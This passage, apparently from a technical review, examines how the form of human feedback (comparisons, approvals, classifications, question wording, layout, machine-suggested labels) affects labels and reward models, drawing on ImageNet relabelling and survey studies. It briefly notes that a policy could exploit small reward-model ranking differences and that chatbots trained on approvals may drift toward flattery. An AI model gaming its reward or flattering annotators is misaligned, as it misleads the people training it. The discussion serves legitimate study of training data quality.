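They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the failure rate to 13%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. They did not use the reward models to train a chatbot.

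### How far preferences can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far preference training can fall short of the best achievable average value. Their measure, distortion, is that best value divided by the average value a training method achieves, in the worst case for that method. For the college question with answers A and B, error-free preferences give a ratio of 0.69/0.36, or about 1.9.

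Their model lets users make mistakes. Each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ(β[u(x) − u(y)])

where u is the user's value for an answer and β measures how reliably users pick the answer they value more. With β = 4.6, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

These mistakes can help, because users make them more often when the two values are close. On the college question with β = 4.6, the majority picks A only 56% of the time, while the minority picks B 98% of the time, so B wins 66% of all comparisons. A wins only if β is above about 32. At that level, users pick the better answer 83% of the time when the values differ by 0.05. Similar noise around the acceptance threshold corrects the approval result on the vaccine question. If users approve with probability σ(β[u − 0.5]) and β = 4.6, the full explanation gets 84%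 approval and the summary 56%.

But noise can't fully reveal how much people care, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in value between two answers grows. Suppose that 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every pair of answers splits users' choices about evenly, so the developer can't tell which answer is special. Yet its average value is 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others. Approvals with a threshold of 0.5 would identify it, since 19% of users would approve the special answer and nobody would approve the rest.

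Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove a general limit. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, that all users share the same β, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons from randomly drawn users, one from each. They consider a single prompt, so the result leaves out any errors in generalizing to new prompts. When there are many possible answers, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

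(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 for β = 4.6. In the worst case, users get a little under half of the average value they could have had.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons on average, instead of giving each answer a score. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, its distortion is at most 5.5 for β = 4.6. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers that bound to about 4.7.

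A limit on drift can make the loss much larger, so that it grows exponentially with β. This happens when the answers in the training comparisons differ from those the policy can give. Suppose 96% of users value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 4% value only B, at 1. C makes up 98% of the answers in the training data, but the starting policy almost never produces it, and the limit on drift keeps the policy from learning to. With β = 4.6, B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 4.4%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and the policy learns to give B, although A's average value is nearly five times as high. Direct comparisons of A with B would have favored A by 69% to 31%, but the training data contain hardly any.

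Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the standard method in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls the method "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". They study a version that clips rewards (caps extreme scores) and focus on the mismatch between the training data and the starting policy.

Distortion describes the worst possible population, and real users may lose far less. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the loss against those ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favorite answer that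 the policy is free to give. On the college question, a chatbot that knew which students needed aid could give each group its preferred answer.

### More than one threshold

The limit that Gölz and colleagues prove applies to comparisons. With approvals, a developer can recover some of the lost information by adding thresholds. Suppose annotators call an answer "poor" if its value is below 0.5, "acceptable" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "very good" if it is above 0.75. If these labels count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the college answers score 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B, and the vaccine answers score 0.50 for A and 0.90 for B. The right answer, B, wins both times, but if "acceptable" counted as 0.95, the vaccine summary would win again.

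*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) proves a general version for elections in which voters sort candidates into bands separated by fixed thresholds. With m candidates and t thresholds, the paper's voting rule has a distortion of at most 2(2m)^(1/t). For eight candidates, the maximum is 32 with one threshold, 8 with two and 4 with four. The theorem assumes that voters apply the thresholds exactly. It also assumes that each voter's values add up to 1, which isn't true of the college and vaccine examples.

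Differences between annotators can have a similar effect. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of their values, an answer worth 0.55 to someone has a 55% chance of clearing that person's threshold. The approval rate then equals the average value, so the most approved answer to each of the two questions is the right one. The result fails if, for example, the students who need grants are also stricter than the rest.

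A drawback of varied thresholds is that recovering the true order of the items can take a large number of ratings. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds this for users who agree on the order but have different, unknown thresholds. A user's ratings distinguish two answers only if that user's threshold falls between them, and the developer doesn't know in advance which users have such a threshold.

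Numerical ratings avoid thresholds if people can report their values accurately. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict accurate ratings by minimizing squared error converges to the average value, even with hidden context. But real ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale.

### Shared facts and contested categories

Classification avoids the problem of conflicting values when the categories describe a fact that is the same for everyone. If 70% of annotators say that Germany reunified in 1990 and 30% say 1989, the 30% are mistaken, and the developer can use the majority's label without sacrificing anyone's interests. The majority can still be wrong if annotators share a systematic error.

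Preferences can also work in such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preferences rank answers by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. Careless errors about a date could meet these requirements. The college question doesn't, because the minority's view of A and B differs from the majority's in a consistent direction.

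The problem returns when people disagree about what belongs in a category. Suppose 40% of people find a joke deeply hurtful and classify it as offensive, while 60% find it mildly amusing and classify it as harmless. The majority label is "harmless", and a reward model that predicts the whole distribution will assign "offensive" a 40% probability. Neither output determines how to weigh the hurt against the amusement, so the developer would have to decide that even if all annotators understood the joke perfectly.

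A stricter definition can make annotators agree. "Does this answer mention every grant the student could receive?" is a factual question, and rich and poor annotators should answer it the same way. But a developer who rewards a yes has already decided that helping the 40% who need the grants matters more than slightly inconveniencing everyone else.

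## Image-labelling experiments: approving a label versus choosing one

Image labelling is a good setting for testing whether people make different mistakes when they approve one proposed label than when they choose among several. The breed of a dog in a photograph is a matter of fact, so people who give it different labels can't all be right. Researchers have studied this most closely in ImageNet, a collection of photographs used since 2010 to train and compare classifiers (models that name the object in an image). Its labels came from approval feedback. The evidence concerns these labels and the classifiers trained on them, not reward models.

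### How ImageNet got its labels

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images for testing classifiers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built it. For each class, they entered the name and its synonyms into several image search engines. To find more whippets, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The search query fixed the label, so a photo that came up for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

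Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the photos. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to its Wikipedia article and a set of images, and selected the images that contained the object. Workers did not see the other 999 classes, and the team told them to ignore clutter and other objects. Several workers judged each image, and the team kept it if a "convincing majority" approved. The size of that majority varied by class, because workers agree more easily about cats than about Burmese cats. The search engines therefore supplied the candidates, and workers approved a candidate by selecting it.

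Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images, found 5 errors, and estimated that 99.7% of the labels were correct. This matched the result of an earlier check by an independent group. But both checks started from the label the image already had, so a checker who can't tell two terriers apart would miss the same mistakes as the original workers.

### Asking both questions about the same images

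Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested what happens when workers can see the alternative labels. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and combined each image's official label with the top five predictions of ten classifiers, which gave about 14 plausible labels per image.

The first task, CONTAINS, asked the same question that was used to label ImageNet. Workers saw a grid of 48 images and one class name, and selected the images that contained the object. Up to nine workers judged each image-label pair. In the second task, CLASSIFY, new workers saw one image beside a short list of labels: the official label and others that workers had approved in CONTAINS. They picked one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. If they couldn't decide between two labels for the same object, they had to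 guess.

In CONTAINS, workers approved some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Even when a photo showed only one object, as many as ten labels often got approvals from two or more workers.

Leniency alone would not produce the 40% figure, because people who approve every label above a fixed threshold would still approve the right label most often. When a wrong label gets at least as many approvals as the right one, approval rates cannot rank the two correctly.

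However, a tie can occur without anyone making a mistake. In a photo of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, all three labels are correct. CLASSIFY workers found two or more objects in 2,156 of the images, or more than a fifth. Even if all of these were among the 40%, roughly 18% of images would still have a strong rival label and no second object to explain it. Some of those rivals are near-synonyms. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and a worker can approve both without misreading the image.

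Chance also produces some ties. Suppose 70% of people would approve one label and 90% would approve another. With nine workers judging each label, the first would still tie with or beat the second about 21% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with only five workers per label, which should have made such chance results more common, and found little change. Chance therefore probably explains only a small part of the result.

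Workers settled on far fewer labels in CLASSIFY than in CONTAINS. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the confusion in CONTAINS came partly from the question, not just from the workers' lack of expertise. But the rules of the task account for some of the drop. Each of the nine CLASSIFY workers named one main label, so at most four labels could get two or more votes, while in CONTAINS all 14 could. A worker unsure which of two terrier breeds an image showed would approve both in CONTAINS and guess in CLASSIFY, but would be equally confused in both tasks.

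The experiment also had no answer key. The CLASSIFY workers' main label matched the official one for about 80% of images. The other 20% could include images with wrong official labels, images the workers got wrong and images with several prominent objects. The comparison therefore shows that changing the question changes the labels, but it doesn't show how much more accurate the new labels are.

For 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most workers chose a different main object from the one in the official label. The original workers may still have answered correctly, since these images did contain the object they were asked about. If the label was meant to name the main object, the mistake was in the question. A developer could fix this and still use approval feedback by asking "Is this the main object?"

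CLASSIFY has three limitations. Apart from the official label, workers could choose only labels that a classifier had proposed and at least one worker had approved earlier in CONTAINS. Tsipras and colleagues also ran CLASSIFY on only 6,761 of the 10,000 images. They left out those where the official label had clearly won, and another 150 where nobody had approved it, which were probably labelling mistakes. The results therefore describe the ambiguous images better than the whole dataset. Finally, the workers weren't experts, and seeing the names of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds wouldn't teach them to tell the breeds apart.

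### Two attempts to correct the labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the ImageNet validation set with the alternative labels in view. They give examples of labels that seem reasonable until one sees a better option, such as "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus.

Six classifiers proposed labels, and raters saw up to eight of them at once beside the image. For each label, they answered yes if they were 95% sure the object was there, no if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and maybe otherwise. Five raters judged each image, and a statistical method estimated each rater's error rate before combining the answers. This procedure is partway between approval and classification, because raters gave a separate verdict on each label but could compare it with the others. In a follow-up study, raters examined classifier predictions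 that counted as wrong under ImageNet's original labels or the new ones. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the new labels had removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

Beyer and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from seeing the alternatives, because no group of raters judged the same labels one at a time. The 95% rule, the "maybe" option or the statistical method may also have helped. They also kept the official label without human review for the 25,111 images where all the proposing classifiers agreed with it. If the classifiers had learned a mistake from ImageNet, it would remain in these labels. For animals, where raters often lacked the knowledge to decide, they counted the official label as a sixth rater. Their study is therefore weakest on fine distinctions between species and breeds, where a non-expert is especially likely to approve a label that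 is close but wrong.

The most thorough correction came six years later, when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) described ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, assigned them groups of similar classes, and had them study and often rewrite each class definition before labelling. The annotators then drew a box around each object, using reference websites and model suggestions.

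Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. Their counts divide these into three groups.

| Finding | Images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, different from the official one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, none of them the official one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

This is about 40 times the error rate that Russakovsky and colleagues estimated. One of the corrected images was labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American snake that, to a non-expert, looks almost identical. The annotators identified it by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A checker who only compared the photo with the proposed label would probably have approved it. But part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the new definitions, since redefining a class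 also changes which labels count as wrong.

The ReImageNet annotators gave more than one label to 33.3% of images, compared with 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues and 14.9% for Beyer and colleagues. The figure depends on how hard people look. The ReImageNet annotators at first marked every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. Volkov and colleagues then limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately.

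Volkov and colleagues attribute ImageNet's problems largely to minimally trained workers, while Tsipras and colleagues also blame the question those workers were asked. ReImageNet can't settle the disagreement because it changed the training, definitions, question and tools together. It also introduced suggestions from models, which may have steered the annotators, a risk that researchers have measured in text annotation. None of the three studies separated the two explanations, which would require asking trained and untrained people both questions about the same images and scoring their answers against expert labels.

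### What classifiers learned from the labels

Errors in labels matter more if the trained system learns them. Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers were about 10 percentage points less accurate on images with several objects. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the image as correct, so the classifiers were usually naming an object that was there.

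When an image contained several objects, the classifiers picked the officially labelled one much more often than chance would predict. They did so even for the 650 images where workers considered another object more important. For example, when a photo showed a soldier in military uniform wearing a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, workers chose the uniform as the main object but classifiers predicted "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned that uniforms often appear in photos labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhaubes rarely appear in photos labelled "military uniform". This pattern comes from the search results, and it helps a classifier guess which query found the photo.

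Beyer and colleagues found the same tendency by comparing classifiers with a hypothetical guesser who knew every valid label for an image and picked one at random. For the class "desktop computer", this guesser would match the official label only 29.9% of the time, because most of the photos also show a monitor and a keyboard. Two of the best classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. This may have an innocent explanation. A search for "desktop computer" probably returns photos in which the computer is prominent, so a classifier that names the most prominent object would beat random guessing. That explanation doesn't apply to the 650 images, where people thought a different object stood out.

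Classifiers can also inherit the accuracy of a good candidate source. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes for which workers approved both labels on images of either class. Classifiers still separated some of these pairs well, probably because the search engines had already separated them. For other pairs, every classifier did little better than chance, probably because the search results were mixed and the workers hadn't sorted them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the accuracy of accepted labels depended mostly on the source.

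ReImageNet allows a more direct test because Volkov and colleagues evaluated both models that learned from ImageNet's labels and models that learned mainly from other data. The table gives the models' accuracy on images with one valid label.

| Model | Main training | Official label right | Official label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images paired with text | 93.6% | 43.0% |
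| GPT-5.4 | General text and images | 80.9% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 leads by a wide margin when the official label is right and comes last when that label is wrong. A model that had learned ImageNet's wrong labels as well as its correct ones would show this pattern. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Volkov and colleagues are rechecking the labels with suggestions from multimodal language models, the same type of model as GPT-5.4. If the suggestions influence the annotators, the new labels will favour models of that type.

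Wrong training labels reduce a classifier's measured overall accuracy by a fairly small amount. Beyer and colleagues used a strong model to find training images whose labels looked wrong, and removed about 10% of the training set. After a long training run, a standard classifier scored 83.3% against the corrected validation labels, up from 81.6% without the cleaning. They raised this to 84.1% by replacing the multi-class loss with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, the same formula that reward models use for approvals.

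But the model that did the cleaning had learned from the same kind of labels, so it could detect only wrong labels that broke the usual pattern. If search engines regularly return the wrong snake for a query, the wrong label becomes part of the pattern and the cleaning doesn't remove it. The gain from cleaning is therefore better evidence of the harm from irregular mistakes than of the harm from systematic ones.

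### Why accepted items look better than they are

Approvals can mislead a developer even if every worker is careful and unbiased. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case in ImageNet-v2, a test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 to imitate the original ImageNet test set. Recht's team collected new photos, had about ten workers judge each one, and chose photos so that their approval rates matched those of the original images. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set.

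Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

Selecting images by their approval rate also overstates how many people would approve them. Suppose a search returns 300 clear photos that 90% of people would approve and 700 doubtful ones that 60% would approve. Ten workers judge each photo, and the developer keeps those with at least nine approvals. On average, 221 clear photos and 32 doubtful ones pass. The workers' approval rate for these photos is 94%, but a new group of workers would approve them only 86% of the time. The doubtful photos passed because their first ten judges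 happened to be unusually favourable, and so did some of the clear ones.

Collecting more photos doesn't reduce this bias, but collecting more judgments of each photo does. Engstrom and colleagues show this in a simple model where n workers judge each image and the approval rates of the candidate images follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The team wants the selected images to match a slightly better distribution, with parameters α + 1 and β. The selected images then follow a mixture:

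share from the intended distribution = n / (n + α + β)

share from the unfiltered candidates = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

If α and β are both 2, ten workers per image give a mixture that is 71% intended and 29% unfiltered. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9%.

Recht and colleagues had measured average approval rates of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, and this time the original images had the higher rate, 85.2% against 80.7%. Both rates rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers. But the bias also appeared in the first study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues selected images using five of that study's workers and checked them with the rest, the first five overstated the approval rate by 2 to 3 percentage points.

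After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that the loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, down from 11.7. The figure depends on their statistical model, and another method gave 4.6. They did not account for some workers approving more readily than others whatever the image, and they think that doing so might explain more of the remaining gap.

This error comes from filtering on a noisy measurement, not from the yes-or-no question itself. A developer who kept the items with the highest ratings, or the most wins in a few comparisons, would overestimate their quality in the same way.

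### From photographs to chatbot answers

The selection effect also applies to chatbots, and it can be larger there because a developer often has only one judgment per answer. If the 1,000 photos in the example were chatbot answers with one vote each, 690 would pass on average. Each would have a 100% approval rate, but a second annotator would approve only 72% of them. A reward model trained on all the votes, including the rejections, avoids this problem because its predictions converge to the true approval rates. The problem returns if the developer picks the answers with the highest predicted scores, since some of those scores will be too high by chance.

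Annotators can approve a chatbot's near-misses for the same reason that ImageNet workers approved the wrong terrier. Someone who doesn't know when Germany reunified has little reason to reject the answer 1989. But the ImageNet team reduced the votes on each image to a decision to keep or discard it, and classifiers learned only from the images it kept. A reward model can instead use the difference between an answer that 90% of annotators approve and one that 60% approve. It errs when a near-miss gets as many approvals as the right answer. That happened for nearly 40% of the images that Tsipras and colleagues studied, but the percentage doesn't transfer to chatbot answers, because they used classifiers to find labels that were likely to be confused.

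CLASSIFY has no close equivalent for open-ended chatbot answers such as essays, because nobody can list every possible answer. Showing a second essay would turn the task into a comparison between two candidates, which these experiments didn't test.

ImageNet also differs from chatbot training because the search engines that supplied its images didn't adapt to the workers' approvals, so the share of near-misses stayed the same however lenient the workers were. A chatbot trained on approvals will produce more of whatever annotators accept. ImageNet's workers also had no flattery to reward. Their mistakes came mostly from missing knowledge and unclear categories, so we can't tell from them whether seeing the alternatives would make an annotator less likely to reward flattery.

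## Experiments on question wording and suggested answers

In the ImageNet experiments, people who could see the alternative labels chose fewer of them. But asking people to classify can also influence their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people who classify an item's features report more rule-breaking than people who judge directly whether the item breaks the rule.

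### Describing an item and judging it

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features. For example, a dog broke the pet policy if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, they gathered 2,000 photos or comments, and two groups of 20 people judged every item.

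One group answered yes or no for each of the three features without ever seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a person said yes to any of them. The other group read the rule, answered yes or no to whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. The first task is classification feedback, and the second resembles approval feedback because it asks for a single verdict.

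The feature questions produced more violations than the other method for all four rules, although the two methods would give the same results if people applied the rules literally. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. Such a test can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so for comments only the average difference is evidence of a gap.

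Accumulated errors may explain part of the gap. If people wrongly say yes to each of three features 10% of the time, independently, 27% of them will report at least one feature that isn't there. But for 11 of the 12 features in the study, people who had read the rule were also less likely to report the individual feature. This comparison is imperfect because someone who has just decided that a dog may stay has a reason not to call it large.

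Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap. It remained when they told the first group what the judgments were for without giving them the rule. Asking the second group whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it violated the rule, also made no difference.

They suggest that people give a borderline item the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. In signal detection theory, this is a change of criterion in response to the payoffs. If half of people would call a certain dog large, and everyone then raised their criterion by half a standard deviation, 31% would say the dog breaks the rule.

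The difference carried over to classifiers trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on violation labels derived from the feature questions and another on direct verdicts, then tested both on new items labeled with direct verdicts. The models trained on feature-derived labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Their accuracy was lower by about as much as adding 20% to 40% random label noise would lower it. For comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, however.

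The test favoured the models trained on verdicts, because it treated verdicts as the right answers. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict how people would apply the rule. A forum that wants an automatic moderator to decide as its members would should ask them which comments break the rules. If it instead asks which comments contain obscene language and removes all of those, it will remove some that the members would have allowed. But if the forum wants to know how common obscene language is, the verdicts are the labels with the systematic error.

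The same choice arises with the chatbot that dates German reunification to 1989. An annotator could reasonably answer yes to both "Does this answer contain a factual error?" and "Is this answer acceptable?", so a developer who cares about accuracy should ask the first.

### Saying yes by default

Balagopalan and colleagues reversed the wording of the rule question but not the feature questions, so some of the extra violations could come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a question whatever its content. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one proposed explanation, that people automatically accept a statement as they read it and need extra effort to reconsider it. On this account, people who lack the ability or motivation to make that effort will agree with both a statement and its opposite.

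Researchers can measure acquiescence by giving one group a statement and another group its negation. In survey experiments from 2023 that they later corrected, Hill and Roberts (2025) did this with 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories in the United States and China. On all but one question, more people accepted the claim when they had to agree with it than when they had to reject its negation. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server, but only 22% rejected the negation.

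Hill and Roberts correct for the habit by assuming that it shifts both versions by the same amount in opposite directions:

share agreeing with the claim = true share + δ

share rejecting the negation = true share − δ

The average of the two shares is then the true share, and δ is half the difference between them. For the FBI question, the corrected share is 43% and δ is 21 percentage points. The correction fails if the negation is harder to understand than the original, because the two shifts may then differ.

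The size of the effect depends heavily on who answers. In the original American survey, the average gap between the two versions was about 15 points. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a 2025 replication that found an average gap of 12 points on the same survey platform, but only 5 points in a panel with better-quality respondents.

Hill and Roberts originally found more acquiescence among less educated people, but the survey company had mistakenly entered −3105 as the education level of 14 respondents. With those entries removed, the most educated people appeared to acquiesce the most. This pattern appeared again in the replication on the original platform, but not in the better panel. The replication's explanation is that the pattern came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom may have invented their degrees. Attention checks did not fully solve the problem,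 and developers who recruit annotators from similar platforms may face it too.

Like leniency, acquiescence harms a reward model mainly when it favours some answers over others. This could happen if people default to yes mostly when they don't know whether an answer is right, because that raises approval of answers that are hard to check. Suppose a chatbot can give a plain answer with a small flaw, which 60% of annotators approve, or a technical answer that is completely wrong, which only 30% know enough to reject. If the other 70% approved the technical answer half the time, it would get 35% approval, but if they approved it 90% of the time, it would get 63%, more than the plain answer.

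Reversing the question would expose the problem. If asked "Is this answer wrong?", the 30% who know would say yes, and so would 90% of the rest, leaving 7% who accept the answer. Averaging that with the 63% who accept it under the original wording gives 35%, the same as if those who don't know guessed evenly. But the experiments on acquiescence used survey statements, and a thumbs-up button might produce more or less of it.

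Another remedy is to replace agree-or-disagree options with ones that describe the thing being measured. A survey can ask people how satisfied they are, with options from "not at all" to "extremely", instead of asking whether they agree that they are extremely satisfied. Researchers call this an item-specific question. It resembles asking an annotator whether an answer is correct, partly correct or wrong, instead of whether they agree that it is correct.

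Item-specific questions seem to work better than agree/disagree questions, but researchers disagree about how much they help. In *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions* (2021), Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found mixed results, with more studies favouring item-specific questions on validity and reliability. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) found that agree/disagree answers were less reliable, and that statements containing "not" were the least reliable of all. A developer who reverses half the questions to cancel out acquiescence may therefore get noisier labels.

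*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) disagrees, finding little evidence that item-specific options improve data quality. The two sides partly measure different things. Reliability is how consistent people's answers are, so improving it wouldn't show that the new question had removed a tendency to say yes.

### One screen or several

A developer who wants several labels for each item can show all the labels on one screen and ask annotators to tick those that apply, or ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) compared five such layouts by having 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They assigned each person to a layout at random, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Everyone read the same definitions.

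| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

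People applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. ImageNet workers also accepted more labels when they judged each one alone. But Kern and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether the single screen prevented unwarranted yeses or caused people to miss labels that applied.

Kern and colleagues suggest two ways the single screen could have lowered the counts. People may have ticked one label and moved on, or seeing the labels together may have led them to exaggerate the difference between hate speech and offensive language. The first explanation would fit the larger drop for offensive language, which came second on the screen. The researchers never tried the opposite order and say in hindsight that they should have.

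Order also mattered when people went through all the tweets twice. They applied each label less often when it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired. A developer who always asks about accuracy first and tone second could therefore record fewer problems with tone for reasons unrelated to the answers.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, separately on the labels from each layout to produce five classifiers. The classifiers learned some of the differences between the sets of labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, the single-screen classifier agreed with the other four at 0.68 to 0.75 when predicting offensive language, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

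The change of layout moved the share of offensive tweets by up to 7 points, but it changed the quality of the ranking by no more than 2 points. One measure of ranking is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a tweet that people marked as offensive than to one they didn't. For offensive language, this chance was 84.6% for the single-screen classifier and between 85.7% and 86.6% for the others. For hate speech, the single-screen classifier did slightly better, at 80.6% against 79.4% to 80.3%.

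A change of layout like this might do little harm to a reward model, which mostly needs to get the ranking right. But Kern and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and did not use the classifiers' scores to train a policy. Such a policy could have exploited even small differences in ranking.

### Correcting a machine's suggestion

Many annotation projects save effort by having a machine propose labels and people correct them. This is approval feedback with an added option to replace a rejected label. Anchoring can bias the corrections, because people's judgments tend to stay close to a value they have already seen.

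Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring in a task with detailed rules. Five students labelled the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each word, they gave its part of speech, the word it depended on and the type of dependency. The students had trained for two months and then done similar work for five months, so they were much more expert than typical crowd workers.

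For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and a second reviewed them. A third and fourth student reviewed labels from two parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar. The reviewers did not know where the labels came from. To discourage them from approving labels without looking, the form required them to confirm every line.

Berzak and colleagues then scored the parsers against each set of reviewed labels. The table shows how often a parser got both the dependency and its type right.

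| Source of the reviewed labels | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo parser | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG parser | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human-based labels, but each scored 6 to 7 points higher against labels that reviewers had made starting from its own output. Each also gained 2 to 3 points when the reviewers had started from the other parser's output, probably because the parsers shared some mistakes or habits. The human-based labels had also been reviewed, so the experiment compares starting from a person's labels with starting from a machine's and doesn't test how reviewing differs from working alone.

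Drift towards a suggestion can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose an annotator who is right 80% of the time when working alone accepts half of all suggestions without checking them, and is still right 80% of the time on the rest. The annotator's overall accuracy rises to 87.5% if the suggestions are 95% accurate, but falls to 70% if they are 60% accurate. The labels move towards the suggestion in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell an improvement from a decline.

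Berzak and colleagues got such evidence by asking the fifth student to judge the disagreements without knowing which labels came from which source. The judges preferred the human-based labels in 62% to 64% of disagreements with the Turbo-based labels and 57% to 61% of those with the RBG-based labels. Starting from a parser's output therefore made the labels slightly worse. The human-based and Turbo-based labels disagreed about which word another depended on for 444 of 6,979 words. If the judges were right, the Turbo-based labels had about 124 more errors, or 1.8% of all words.

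Most of the damage came from suggestions that only one parser had made. When a reviewer approved one of these and the human-based label was different, the judges preferred the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time, compared with only 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the suggestion. A second source of suggestions can help identify those that need a closer look, though it won't reveal mistakes that both sources make.

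An earlier study for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled text, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that correcting a machine's part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better, more consistent results. Both findings can be true, because the result depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the annotators. But consistency is weak evidence of quality here, because annotators who see the same suggestion tend to agree with one another even when it is wrong.

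Language models can now suggest labels for tasks that have no detailed rulebook. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers, mostly using 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. For each quote, five people in each group marked which of 20 themes appeared. One group worked without help, and the others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a text list, as a text list with a note that they came from an AI, or already highlighted in the form.

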